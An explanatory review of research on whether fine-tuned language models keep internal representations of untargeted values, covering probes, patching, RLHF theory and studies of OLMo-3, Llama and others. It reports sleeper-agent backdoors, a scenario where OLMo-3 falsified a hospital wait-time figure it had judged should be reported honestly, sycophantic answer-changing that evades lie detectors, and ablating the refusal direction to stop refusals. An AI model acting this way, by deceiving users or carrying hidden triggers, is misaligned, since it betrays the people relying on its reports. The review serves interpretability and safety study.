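# Do Fine-Tuned Language Models Keep Representations of Values Their Reward Never Targeted?

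## What it means for a tuned model to keep a value

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In that text, people praise kindness, excuse lies and argue about whether fish feel pain, so a model that predicts it well learns a good deal about human values. Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, but this training rewards far fewer qualities, such as helpfulness and declining dangerous requests. The values it doesn't reward might disappear, keep influencing the model's answers, or remain in the network without showing in anything the assistant ordinarily writes.

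An untargeted value is one that developers did not intentionally use to score responses or select tuning data. For example, concern for animals is untargeted in a model tuned only for helpfulness. If such values survive tuning, they may still guide the model in situations its developers did not think to train for. This persistence is a problem when a harmful tendency survives training that people believed had removed it.

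### From base model to assistant

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it can predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

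Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The prediction task is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response, not the user's question, counts towards the error. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, used around 10,000 such examples.

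The next stage is preference fine-tuning, whose classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer that gives each response a single number, r. The standard assumption is that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, so only differences in reward matter. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability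 between the preferred response and the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

Since InstructGPT, most training recipes have come to include reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes 2026 pipelines that train nine or more specialist models and then distil them into one.

People disagree about how deeply tuning changes a model. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert thinks this is wrong for current models, though he allows that light post-training mainly draws out what the base model already contains. Post-training took only about 5% of the computation for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, but that share has been rising across the field.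 If tuning only draws out what is already there, most pretrained values should survive somewhere in the model, but this becomes less likely as the training gets heavier.

### Knowing what cruelty is and objecting to it

"Keeping a value" can mean keeping the concept or keeping the disposition to act on it, and a model can easily have one without much of the other. A model needs a good grasp of cruelty to write a convincing villain, to sort abusive messages from harmless ones, or to be cruel on purpose, so finding the concept inside a tuned model does not establish that the model acts on the value. A model could also add a kind sentence about animals to every relevant answer out of habit, with only a weak concept of kindness, so the behaviour does not establish much about the concept either.

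Researchers look for a concept such as cruelty in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. A representation of cruelty is a pattern in those numbers that carries information about cruelty. The pattern is often close to a direction, a vector along which the concept varies. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over a set of cruel texts and subtract the average over a matched set of kind texts. Researchers can also fit a linear probe, a simple predictor, to labelled examples and test it on texts left out of the fitting.

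Four things can happen to a value in tuning:

- It is **preserved** if a probe can still read it and the model still uses it in its behaviour.
- It is **suppressed** if a probe can still read it, or a little training quickly restores it, but ordinary behaviour no longer expresses it.
- It is **reoriented** if it is still readable along a changed direction, so that a probe fitted before tuning reads it less well.
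- It is **erased** if no probe reads it and restoring it is no quicker than teaching it to a model that never had it.

Reorientation changes where a model represents information. The model may or may not still use that information, so reorientation can accompany either preservation or suppression. It is also easy to mistake for erasure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that feature directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that a probe trained at one point in training gets worse at another. Some methods for comparing two models cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. For probes, the remedy is to train a new one on the tuned model and compare it with the original.

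| Outcome | Probe from before tuning | Probe refitted after tuning | Changing the activations | Ordinary behaviour | Relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preserved | Reads it | Reads it | Changes the answers | Expresses the value | Hardly needed |
| Suppressed | Usually reads it | Usually reads it | May bring the value back | Does not express it | Usually fast |
| Reoriented | Reads it less well | Reads it | Works along the new direction | Either | Fast, if needed |
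| Erased | Fails | Fails | Has no specific effect | Does not express it | No faster than in a model that never had it |

These are the textbook readings. In practice every one of the tests can mislead.

### What each test can miss

The main problem with probes is that they may detect information the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with sentence models trained on an artificial task, where probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to that task. Networks encode many things incidentally, so a probe that detects cruelty in a tuned model's activations shows only that the information is present.

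A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept. One safeguard is to give the probe a control task with randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. If a cruelty probe scored 85% on real labels and 80% on random ones, most of its success would come from its own capacity to fit patterns. A probe may also be detecting vocabulary, since cruel sentences contain words like "kick" and "beat" more often than kind ones do. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions, compares the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts, a control that also suits moral texts well. The paper adds that a failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property might be readable at another layer or in a form that no linear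 predictor captures.

To find out whether the model uses the information, one has to interfere with it. Amnesic probing removes a concept and watches what changes. With h for the activations and w for the probe's direction, it replaces h by

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w. If the model's advice about livestock turns callous afterwards, that is evidence that the deleted information was doing work. Steering goes the other way and adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Activation patching copies the relevant component from one input's activations into another's, and checks whether the output moves accordingly.

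Barez and colleagues describe at length how interventions can also fail. Behaviour may stay the same after a deletion even if the model was using the deleted information, because the model may then rely on a second copy elsewhere. A deletion may also leave traces or damage neighbouring concepts. Steering can disturb several features at once, or produce the desired output through a pathway the model does not normally use. A successful intervention is still much better evidence than a successful probe that the model uses a representation, so it helps to check whether a study reporting "preserved" values ran one.

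Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness. They measure what people ultimately care about, but they cannot show whether a value was erased or only suppressed. A model that never mentions animal suffering in response to 500 test prompts may have lost the concept, or it may still have it and mention it on a later prompt.

Latent misalignment is a harmful disposition that ordinary tests do not show but that some prompts or further training bring out. Knowing what deception is does not count as such a disposition, since every competent model knows that. "Sleeper agents" are the clearest example. Researchers trained these models to behave normally when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and harmfully when it indicated 2024, so a tester who used only 2023 prompts would find nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that a simple direction in the models' activations then separated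 inputs with the trigger from inputs without it almost perfectly. The direction came from contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, with no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It detects the trigger but does not explain how the behaviour works. The researchers thought the two kinds of input lay so far apart in the activations that many directions would have separated them, and a disposition that nobody planted might not stand out so clearly.

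Relearning speed is the remaining test, and it best distinguishes suppression from erasure. The experimenter briefly trains the tuned model on the missing concept and counts the steps until the concept returns. Because a capable model learns many new things quickly, this count must be compared with the count for a model of similar ability that never had the concept. For a large language model, producing that baseline would mean repeating pretraining on filtered text. Studies of unlearning (training meant to remove particular data from a network) can make this comparison because they use small networks.

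Whether a model appears to have kept something can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten images. On faces, every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten material than the retrained one did, while on handwritten digits every one recovered less. Neither result was predictable from how the models behaved just after unlearning.

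The choice of retraining text matters too, because retraining can easily teach the concept again instead of reviving it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) guards against this by retraining on paragraphs about a topic that leave out direct answers to the test questions, so any improvement on those questions points to information the model still held. It also matters whether the model keeps its other knowledge as it recovers. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), one method's networks regained the forgotten material within four or five passes over the retraining data, but their accuracy on what they should have retained was 0%, which makes their recovery weak evidence that a suppressed memory had returned.

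Slow relearning is also ambiguous evidence that a value was erased. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, timed how long a small language model took to relearn rules of an artificial grammar, and compared this with the same network starting from random parameters. Relearning took longer the further the fine-tuning had gone, and this slowdown began while a probe could still read the rules almost perfectly. They attribute the slowdown to fine-tuning, which had kept making the old outputs less probable, so retraining had to undo that first. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. The definition of "erased" therefore requires a failed probe as well as slow relearning.

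### What ideal preference tuning would do

For preference fine-tuning, theory gives a definite prediction about untargeted values. Developers rarely let a model chase reward freely, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want and a model that pursues it too hard starts to produce nonsense. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and responses y, training tries to maximise

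average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ base)

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probability distribution over responses has moved from the base model's. It is the average of log(tuned(y|x) / base(y|x)) over the tuned model's own responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a large β keeps the tuned model close to the base model. "Base" here means the model the training stage starts from, which has usually already been through SFT.

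This problem has an exact solution:

tuned(y|x) = base(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the formula's distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the tuned model matches the formula. Physicists call this expression the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces how it reached RLHF through control theory.

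Now take two responses, a and b, to the same prompt. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z(x):

tuned(a|x) / tuned(b|x) = base(a|x) / base(b|x) × exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the two responses keep exactly the relative odds they had before tuning. Shifting probability between them would increase the KL divergence without increasing the expected reward.

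A value can become more or less common during tuning even if the reward ignores it. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of mice in a barn. Each of the starting model's responses is either helpful or unhelpful, and either shows some concern for the mice or shows none. For example, a response that discusses the feelings of mice but gives no usable advice is unhelpful but shows concern. Reward is 1 for a helpful response and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5, so the formula multiplies the weight of each helpful response by exp(2), about 7.39.

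| Response | Before tuning | Reward | Weight | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful, with animal concern | 0.10 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.208 |
| Helpful, without | 0.30 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.623 |
| Unhelpful, with animal concern | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.084 |
| Unhelpful, without | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.084 |

Helpful responses rise from 40% to 83%. Animal concern falls from 40% to about 29%, although the reward never scored it. The odds of concern stay at 1 to 3 among helpful responses and even among unhelpful ones. The whole decline occurs because this model happened to show concern more often in its unhelpful answers. Lowering β would push animal concern further down towards 25%, its share among helpful responses, but never below that. If the two helpful rows had started at 0.30 with concern and 0.10 without, the same reward would have raised animal concern from 60% to 71%.

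All this describes the output probabilities of an ideal optimiser. Real training stops early, samples a tiny fraction of possible responses, and changes parameters that all responses share, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Lambert describes "preference displacement" in DPO, where the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response both fall, the rejected one by more. Some researchers think the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data. We also can't infer representations directly from the formula, because two networks could produce the same four probabilities in the last column with very different activations.

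### Absent, correlated or penalised

It helps to separate three situations that talk of "values the reward didn't target" tends to blur.

If a value is absent from the reward and equally common in high-reward and low-reward responses, the ideal formula leaves its frequency unchanged. Any observed change must come from the ways real training falls short of the ideal. SFT can change the frequency even of a value nobody considered, because each example response about mice either shows concern or doesn't, and the model learns to reproduce that proportion whether or not anybody chose it.

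A value may instead be correlated with what the reward measures. In the mild version, the barn example, the correlation lies in the starting model's own responses. In a stronger version, the reward model itself scores the trait, although nobody intended it to. In RLHF, for example, reward models have favoured longer answers, and preference data that overweights supportive replies has encouraged sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If a reward model gave helpful answers that show concern for animals 0.8 instead of 1, perhaps because the raters found the extra sentence preachy, the odds of concern among helpful answers would drop from 1:3 to about 1:4.5. The equal-reward result would then no longer apply, even though developers would still describe animal welfare as outside their target.

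Finally, training may penalise a concept only in the model's outputs, as when toxic text receives a lower reward. This makes the concept a target in one sense, but the penalty depends only on what the model writes, so it does not target the internal representation. A model that has to avoid insults may still benefit from recognising them. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied a simple version of this in a very small network whose output for one feature had faded. A useful signal for the feature could persist just below the threshold at which a unit becomes active, and restoring a single number to its value from earlier in training partly exposed the signal again. This failed when the network's internal representation had also been free to adapt, and the paper states that its result does not establish that the same dynamics occur in large language models.

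## Moral concepts followed through the training of OLMo-3

The most direct way to find out what tuning does to a value is to examine copies of one model from before, during and after tuning. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes such copies, called checkpoints, from both the pretraining and post-training of its OLMo-3 models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed a small set of moral directions through 25 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and compared them with the direction that governs refusal.

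The two are useful to compare because post-training deliberately teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but teaches the wider difference between moral and neutral conduct at most incidentally. The tuning data presumably contains some moral advice.

### Building the moral subspace

The moral directions come from three datasets. Moral Stories has short narratives about people's actions, Understanding Fables has tales whose moral the reader must infer, and the commonsense part of ETHICS has everyday first-person statements. Each morally loaded text has a neutral partner. In one illustrative pair, Dan stops his car to help a fallen cyclist in the moral version, while in the neutral version he slows down behind a cyclist and waits for the light to change. Reblitz-Richardson took one direction from each dataset, the difference between the mean moral and mean neutral activations at layer 16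 of 32.

These three directions span a three-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation space. Using several datasets guards against mistaking one dataset's style for morality. A more obvious method, keeping enough dimensions to explain 90% of the variation in the moral–neutral differences, required 385 dimensions, and even random directions overlapped heavily with the resulting subspace.

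Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the subspace at each checkpoint and measured its cosine similarity to the subspace from the end of pretraining. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Checkpoint | Similarity to the final pretrained form | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, step 1,000 | 0.869 | 30° |
| End of pretraining | 0.999 | 3° |
| After SFT | 0.757 | 41° |
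| After preference optimization | 0.757 | 41° |
| During reinforcement learning | 0.757–0.759 | 41° |

Most of the structure appeared very early in OLMo-3's pretraining, the first stage of which alone runs to about 1.4 million steps. The only large change afterwards came from SFT. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning hardly changed the subspace's similarity to the base model. Two checkpoints can be equally far from the base model and still differ from each other, but a subspace that kept moving would be unlikely to stay within 0.002 of the same similarity at every checkpoint.

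### What a 40-degree turn does to a probe

Two unrelated directions in a space this large are almost exactly at right angles, so a turn of about 40 degrees leaves a lot of overlap. It does make an old probe worse. Treat the subspace as a single direction for simplicity, and suppose a probe fitted on the base model reads moral content along a unit vector w. After SFT, the difference between moral and neutral texts lies along a new unit vector

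v = 0.757 w + 0.653 u

where u is at right angles to w. The old probe detects only the part along w, so it finds about 76% of the separation that a refitted probe would find. If moral and neutral texts formed two bell curves four standard deviations apart, a refitted probe with its threshold halfway between them would classify 97.7% correctly, and the old probe 93.5%. At two standard deviations apart, the figures would be 84% and 78%. The study reports no accuracy for base-fitted probes on tuned checkpoints, so these numbers are only arithmetic. Real probes could do worse if tuning also shifted the average activation and left the old threshold in the wrong place.

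Freshly fitted probes lost nothing. They distinguished moral from neutral texts with 100% accuracy at all 25 checkpoints, and probes trained on one dataset transferred almost perfectly to the others, which makes it unlikely that they relied on the quirks of one collection. (They used a somewhat broader, five-dimensional representation, so their score does not directly measure the three-dimensional subspace.)

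Reblitz-Richardson describes the change as a single rigid rotation, in which the three dataset directions turned together. The study's calibration figures offer some support for this. The overlap of each direction with the plane spanned by the other two was 0.54, 0.66 and 0.57 in the base model, and 0.52, 0.64 and 0.56 in the finished assistant, so their arrangement relative to each other barely changed as they moved. This is a clear case of reorientation, but it may have little to do with morality. SFT teaches a model to write as an assistant, which could turn many directions at once, and the study gives no matching figure for non-moral concepts.

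### What the refusal decision depends on

Refusal developed differently, with most of its direction forming during post-training. The direction contrasts requests the assistant refuses with requests it accepts, at the last token before the answer begins. Reblitz-Richardson computed a precursor in the base model from the same kinds of harmful and harmless requests. The similarity between the precursor and the finished direction was 0.155, an angle of 81 degrees. This is about twice the 0.070 threshold from a strict chance comparison, so the base model already had a weak forerunner of refusal.

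The study exaggerates the contrast by comparing this 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, which describes only pretraining. Across post-training, the fair comparison is between 0.155 and 0.757. That gap is still large, and noisy estimates don't explain it, since estimating each direction separately from two halves of the prompts gave nearly identical results.

Measuring the overlap between the refusal direction and the moral subspace can't establish whether the newly built refusal decision uses the older moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) explains why in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*. Just before the answer, OLMo-3's activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. Known moral directions had overlaps of 0.40 to 0.47 with the moral subspace there, while random directions reached 0.557. Since the test can't identify known moral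 directions as moral, it can't show that refusal lacks moral content.

The study therefore used activation patching on 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. One illustrative pair asks for help embezzling from an employer, or for help handling the employer's funds honestly. The full patch carries over the whole difference between the two requests' activations. The experimenter then measures how far the activations before the answer move along the refusal direction, and how far along a "judgment" direction that separates approving from disapproving verdicts. A second patch carries only the part of the difference that lies within k moral directions, ranked by how much of the moral–neutral contrast they account for. The result is a fraction,

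R(k) = shift from the restricted patch / shift from the full patch

| Moral directions in the patch (k) | R for judgment | R for refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Random directions transferred almost nothing. Patches that included more moral content reproduced more of the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at three directions. A patch of a single harmfulness direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's moral judgment uses much of the available moral content, while its refusals depend mainly on a signal of harm, most of which lies outside the moral directions. For instance, the model could represent that a request involves betraying a friend without this much affecting whether it refuses.

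This conclusion is plausible but less secure than the table suggests. The study computes an interval for only one comparison of judgment and refusal. The difference there was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and the study estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle it. The gap also depends on the layer measured. At layer 12 of OLMo-3 it was fairly small, with fractions of 0.53 for judgment and 0.43 for refusal. The outcome is also a movement inside the network rather than an actual refusal. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, so there was little refusal behaviour to measure.

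Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, also at layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals apparently draw on a broad range of moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell somewhere in between, but there were too few pairs to classify it. Some models may therefore base refusal narrowly on harm, but this is not a general consequence of tuning.

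### Judging an act wrong and doing it anyway

Models can use their moral understanding for more than refusal. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, October 2026), a follow-up, tested whether assistants act on their own judgments when they have a reason not to. Each of its 248 scenarios had two versions. In one, the model said which option a person should choose. In the other, it took that person's place and made the choice itself.

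In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. Reporting an average below 30 minutes would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3 judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

In 19% of the scenarios that passed a screen, OLMo-3 usually took the action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when the text removed the pressure. The screen selected scenarios partly by how the model had acted in them, so 19% is not a general rate of hypocrisy. The model also reasoned before judging but had to act immediately, which probably explains much of the 10%. The extra effect of pressure is modest. Its interval reaches zero when choices are counted, though an effect does appear in a more sensitive measure based on the probabilities of the options.

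Comparing training recipes gives more direct evidence of what tuning does. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B assistant showed the gap between judgment and action, but Tulu 3, which Ai2 trained from the same pretrained weights, showed no gap that the test could detect. Both started with whatever moral understanding Llama had acquired in pretraining, so the difference in how far they acted on it must come from post-training. A model can therefore retain its knowledge of a value but act on it less, depending on how developers tune it.

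### What a perfect probe score can hide

Probe accuracy of 100% before and after tuning does not rule out a partial loss of the representation. If moral and neutral texts were far enough apart in activation space to begin with, tuning could halve the distance between them and the probe would still separate them perfectly.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) had already reported this problem in a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B. Its moral probes reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 of pretraining and stayed there for the next 32,000 steps. The paper proposes adding random noise to the activations and measuring how much it takes to push accuracy below 60%. In one experiment, peak probe accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 whether the model was fine-tuned on moral stories, on flat statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary text. But the model tuned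 on flat statements tolerated less noise, 5.63 on average, compared with 6.94 for stories and 7.38 for ordinary text. The OLMo-3 study reports no such noise test for its tuned checkpoints, so its perfect scores rule out erasure of the distinction between moral and neutral, but some weakening could have gone unnoticed.

That distinction is also coarse. Detecting that a text concerns morality is easier than telling a betrayal from an injustice, or a slap from a murder. Much of the finer-grained work uses Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted a probe for each of the six in base models of the OLMo family. The probes' directions were distinct but related, with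 an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 among matched non-moral concepts. They did not form the two clusters that the theory predicts (care, fairness and liberty in one, the rest in the other), but the test could not have reached conventional significance, because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three. Base models evidently have some finer moral structure that tuning could disturb.

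It is less clear how much models represent about moral concepts. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, set a much harder test, using crowdworkers' judgments of everyday actions. They split five moral foundations into ten categories, such as care and harm, and scored each action for how typical it was of its category. They then tried to predict all ten scores from the activations of 23 open models. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached an average R² of 0.26, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. For care and harm, the easiest pair to predict, the highest R² was 0.34. In 18 of the 23 models, typical acts of care and typical acts of harm had positively correlated activations, perhaps because both kinds of text describe people suffering.

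These low scores don't contradict OLMo-3's 100%, because the tasks are very different. Each label in Li and colleagues' data also comes from a single crowdworker, and individual judgments are noisy, so even an ideal representation of morality would have scored well below 1. Base, instruction-tuned and safety-specialised versions of the same model generally had similar profiles across layers, and the fine detail was about as weak after tuning as before.

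Li and colleagues then trained four models with DPO on 251,334 of these moral judgments, which made morality an explicit target. The models' accuracy in stating the judgments quickly rose to between 0.69 and 0.78. The researchers also measured whether actions that people judge alike were close together in the models' activations. This score started at around 0.05 and barely changed, although a different method that trained the activations directly raised it to between 0.24 and 0.28. So preference tuning can change a model's moral answers without making its internal representation of morality more like people's.

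The flat score is consistent with the 40-degree turn in OLMo-3, because the score depends only on the angles between activations, and those angles stay the same if all the activations rotate together. The score also wouldn't detect any reorganization unrelated to the human judgments.

By contrast, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found changes in strength when they compared seven base models with their tuned versions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They built a direction for each of five moral foundations from short scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured the distance, in standard deviations, between the scores of posts with and without a given label. All five foundations were separable in all seven base models, at distances from 0.16 to 0.71.

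Tuning then affected the models differently. Separation for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and separation for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, which had the strongest separation of any base model, separation fell for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, no foundation changed by more than 0.14. Testing only whether a concept is readable would have missed nearly all of these changes. Yu and colleagues made each comparison at the layer where the base model had done best, which favours the base model. Some of Qwen's decline may therefore mean only that the information moved to another layer, and Llama's gain is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias.

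They also tested whether the directions affect the models' answers. Steering towards a foundation raised the model's agreement with it on a moral questionnaire, and steering away lowered it. The relationship was nearly linear for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. In the Qwen models, steering of the same relative strength had two to four times less effect after tuning than before. In Llama-3.1-8B its effect more than tripled, and in Mistral-7B it grew about twentyfold. Like any steering result, this doesn't show that the tuned models use these directions when they aren't steered. But it gives some reason to think the changes in separation matter in practice, because the concepts that became harder to read in Qwen also had less effect on its answers when steered.

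The evidence for OLMo-3 itself is narrower. The checkpoint sequence, patching results and noise tests all come from one author's research programme, and other groups have yet to replicate them. Yu and colleagues' results make it likely that moral concepts generally remain readable after tuning, but these results compare only the start and end of post-training, so they cannot confirm that SFT causes most of the turning.

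## Truthfulness, facts and refusal before and after post-training

Moral content stayed readable through OLMo-3's tuning, but it is hard to score because people disagree about morality. It is much easier to check whether a model knows that Paris is in France. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used simple true and false statements to compare base, SFT and finished versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Representations of facts and truthfulness carried over well from the base models, but those of refusal mostly did not.

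The SFT versions and the finished assistants in this comparison start from the same base models, but different groups trained them (Llama's SFT version is the SFT stage of Ai2's Tulu 3). The SFT versions are therefore not earlier stages of the assistants, and any difference between the two may come from the training recipe as well as the training stage.

### Patching Paris into Seattle

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that finds which activations carry a fact. It needs a true sentence, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one that differs only in the city, "The city of Seattle is in France". After each sentence comes "This statement is:", and four worked examples beforehand teach the model to answer TRUE or FALSE. The experimenter then runs the model three times:

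1. The model reads the Paris sentence, and the experimenter saves its activations for every token at every layer.
2. The model reads the Seattle sentence, and the experimenter saves those activations too.
3. The model reads the Seattle sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites one token's activation at one layer with the one saved from the Paris sentence.

The score for that token and layer is log(P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)) after the activation is overwritten. A high score means this single activation was enough to push the model towards treating the false sentence as true. Repeating the third run for every token and layer, and averaging the scores over many sentence pairs, maps where the model holds the relevant information.

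The city, the country and the last token mattered in both the base and tuned models. Across seven datasets, the Llama maps from before and after tuning had correlations between 0.979 and 0.998. One of these datasets consisted of facts from the SFT data. The Mistral maps agreed nearly as well, except on one dataset of negated Spanish translations, where the SFT model usually called false statements true.

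These correlations overstate how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the maps agree perfectly on unimportant words such as "the", and single locations still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overwriting the city's activation in an early layer is also close to editing the sentence, which would affect the output of any model that can do the task. The maps rule out a wholesale relocation of facts, but smaller changes could easily have gone undetected.

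Cross-model patching is more informative. It follows the same steps but takes the saved activation from a different model. In the forward version, the experimenter copies the base model's activation on the Paris sentence into the tuned model as it processes the Seattle sentence. If the tuned model's output then shifts towards TRUE, the tuned model can use the base model's representation. The backward version copies from the tuned model into the base model. Forward patching almost always worked and backward patching often failed, though Du and colleagues show this in heat maps without giving success rates.

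They conclude that the old representations still work after post-training, which also develops new ones. A rotation alone would not explain the asymmetry, because the overlap between two directions is the same whichever one you start from. A rotation like the 40-degree one in OLMo-3 should therefore weaken patching about equally both ways. But if tuning kept the old way of reading facts and added another, the tuned model could use the base model's activations, while the base model could not use everything in the tuned model's. Tools built on a base model may therefore detect the representations that survived tuning but miss the new ones.

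### Truth in plain, negated and flattering answers

Du and colleagues also computed a truthfulness direction for each model from true and false statements. They fitted probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth. On the Llama assistant, the base model's probes did better than the assistant's own on three topics and worse on three, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Steering with the base model's direction also flipped the assistant's TRUE and FALSE answers about as well as steering with the assistant's own did, so by both tests tuning preserved the direction.

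The six topics used only affirmative statements, but negation matters. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested several open models, including OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, on sentences of the form "The city of Seattle is not in France." He measured d′, which is roughly the distance in standard deviations between the scores of true and false statements. Zero is chance, a negative value means false statements scored higher than true ones, and 4.54 was the highest value this test could register.

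Probes fitted to negated statements scored 4.54 in both base models, but the models' own answers scored only 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus. After post-training, the probes still scored 4.54, and the answers rose to 3.10 in OLMo 2 and 4.54 in Apertus. The base models already encoded the information, but their answers did not reflect it until after post-training.

In the base models, a probe fitted to affirmative statements got negated statements backwards, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43, apparently because it detected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, a new probe fitted in the same way got negated statements right, with scores of 0.69 and 3.05. So what the general truth direction tracked had changed, and testing only affirmative statements would have missed this.

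Sycophancy also qualifies the claim that post-training preserves a truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model changed its answer to a science question after a user claimed expertise and gave a different answer. They tested probes trained on other kinds of truth on these cases, measuring the chance that a probe ranks a random honest answer above a random dishonest one, where 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.74 in the base versions of both a 70-billion and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Post-training had moved the models' representation of this kind of lying further from that of other falsehoods. Probes trained on all the kinds of truth together still worked well in the chat models, so the information was still present, but a lie detector built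 from factual statements would mostly miss sycophantic lies.

Post-training may leave a model's factual knowledge intact. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the base Llama-3.1-8B and its assistant version. The late heads that retrieve the answer had nearly identical effects in both. The early heads that carry the user's stated opinion were also largely the same, but post-training had amplified them, giving that opinion more influence on the answer.

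### Why refusal transfers badly

Refusal is the one concept in Du and colleagues' comparison that post-training clearly targets. They computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tested it in two ways. Removing the direction should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The test counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". These are the results for Meta's Llama assistant:

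| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The assistant itself | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT version (Tulu 3) | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the assistant, although adding it to the base model made that model refuse 59% of harmless requests. This fits the OLMo-3 result, in which most of the refusal direction formed during post-training. In the Tulu 3 row, Meta and Ai2 tuned the same base model separately, yet the direction from one tuned model worked fairly well in the other. Their recipes seem to have produced similar refusal mechanisms.

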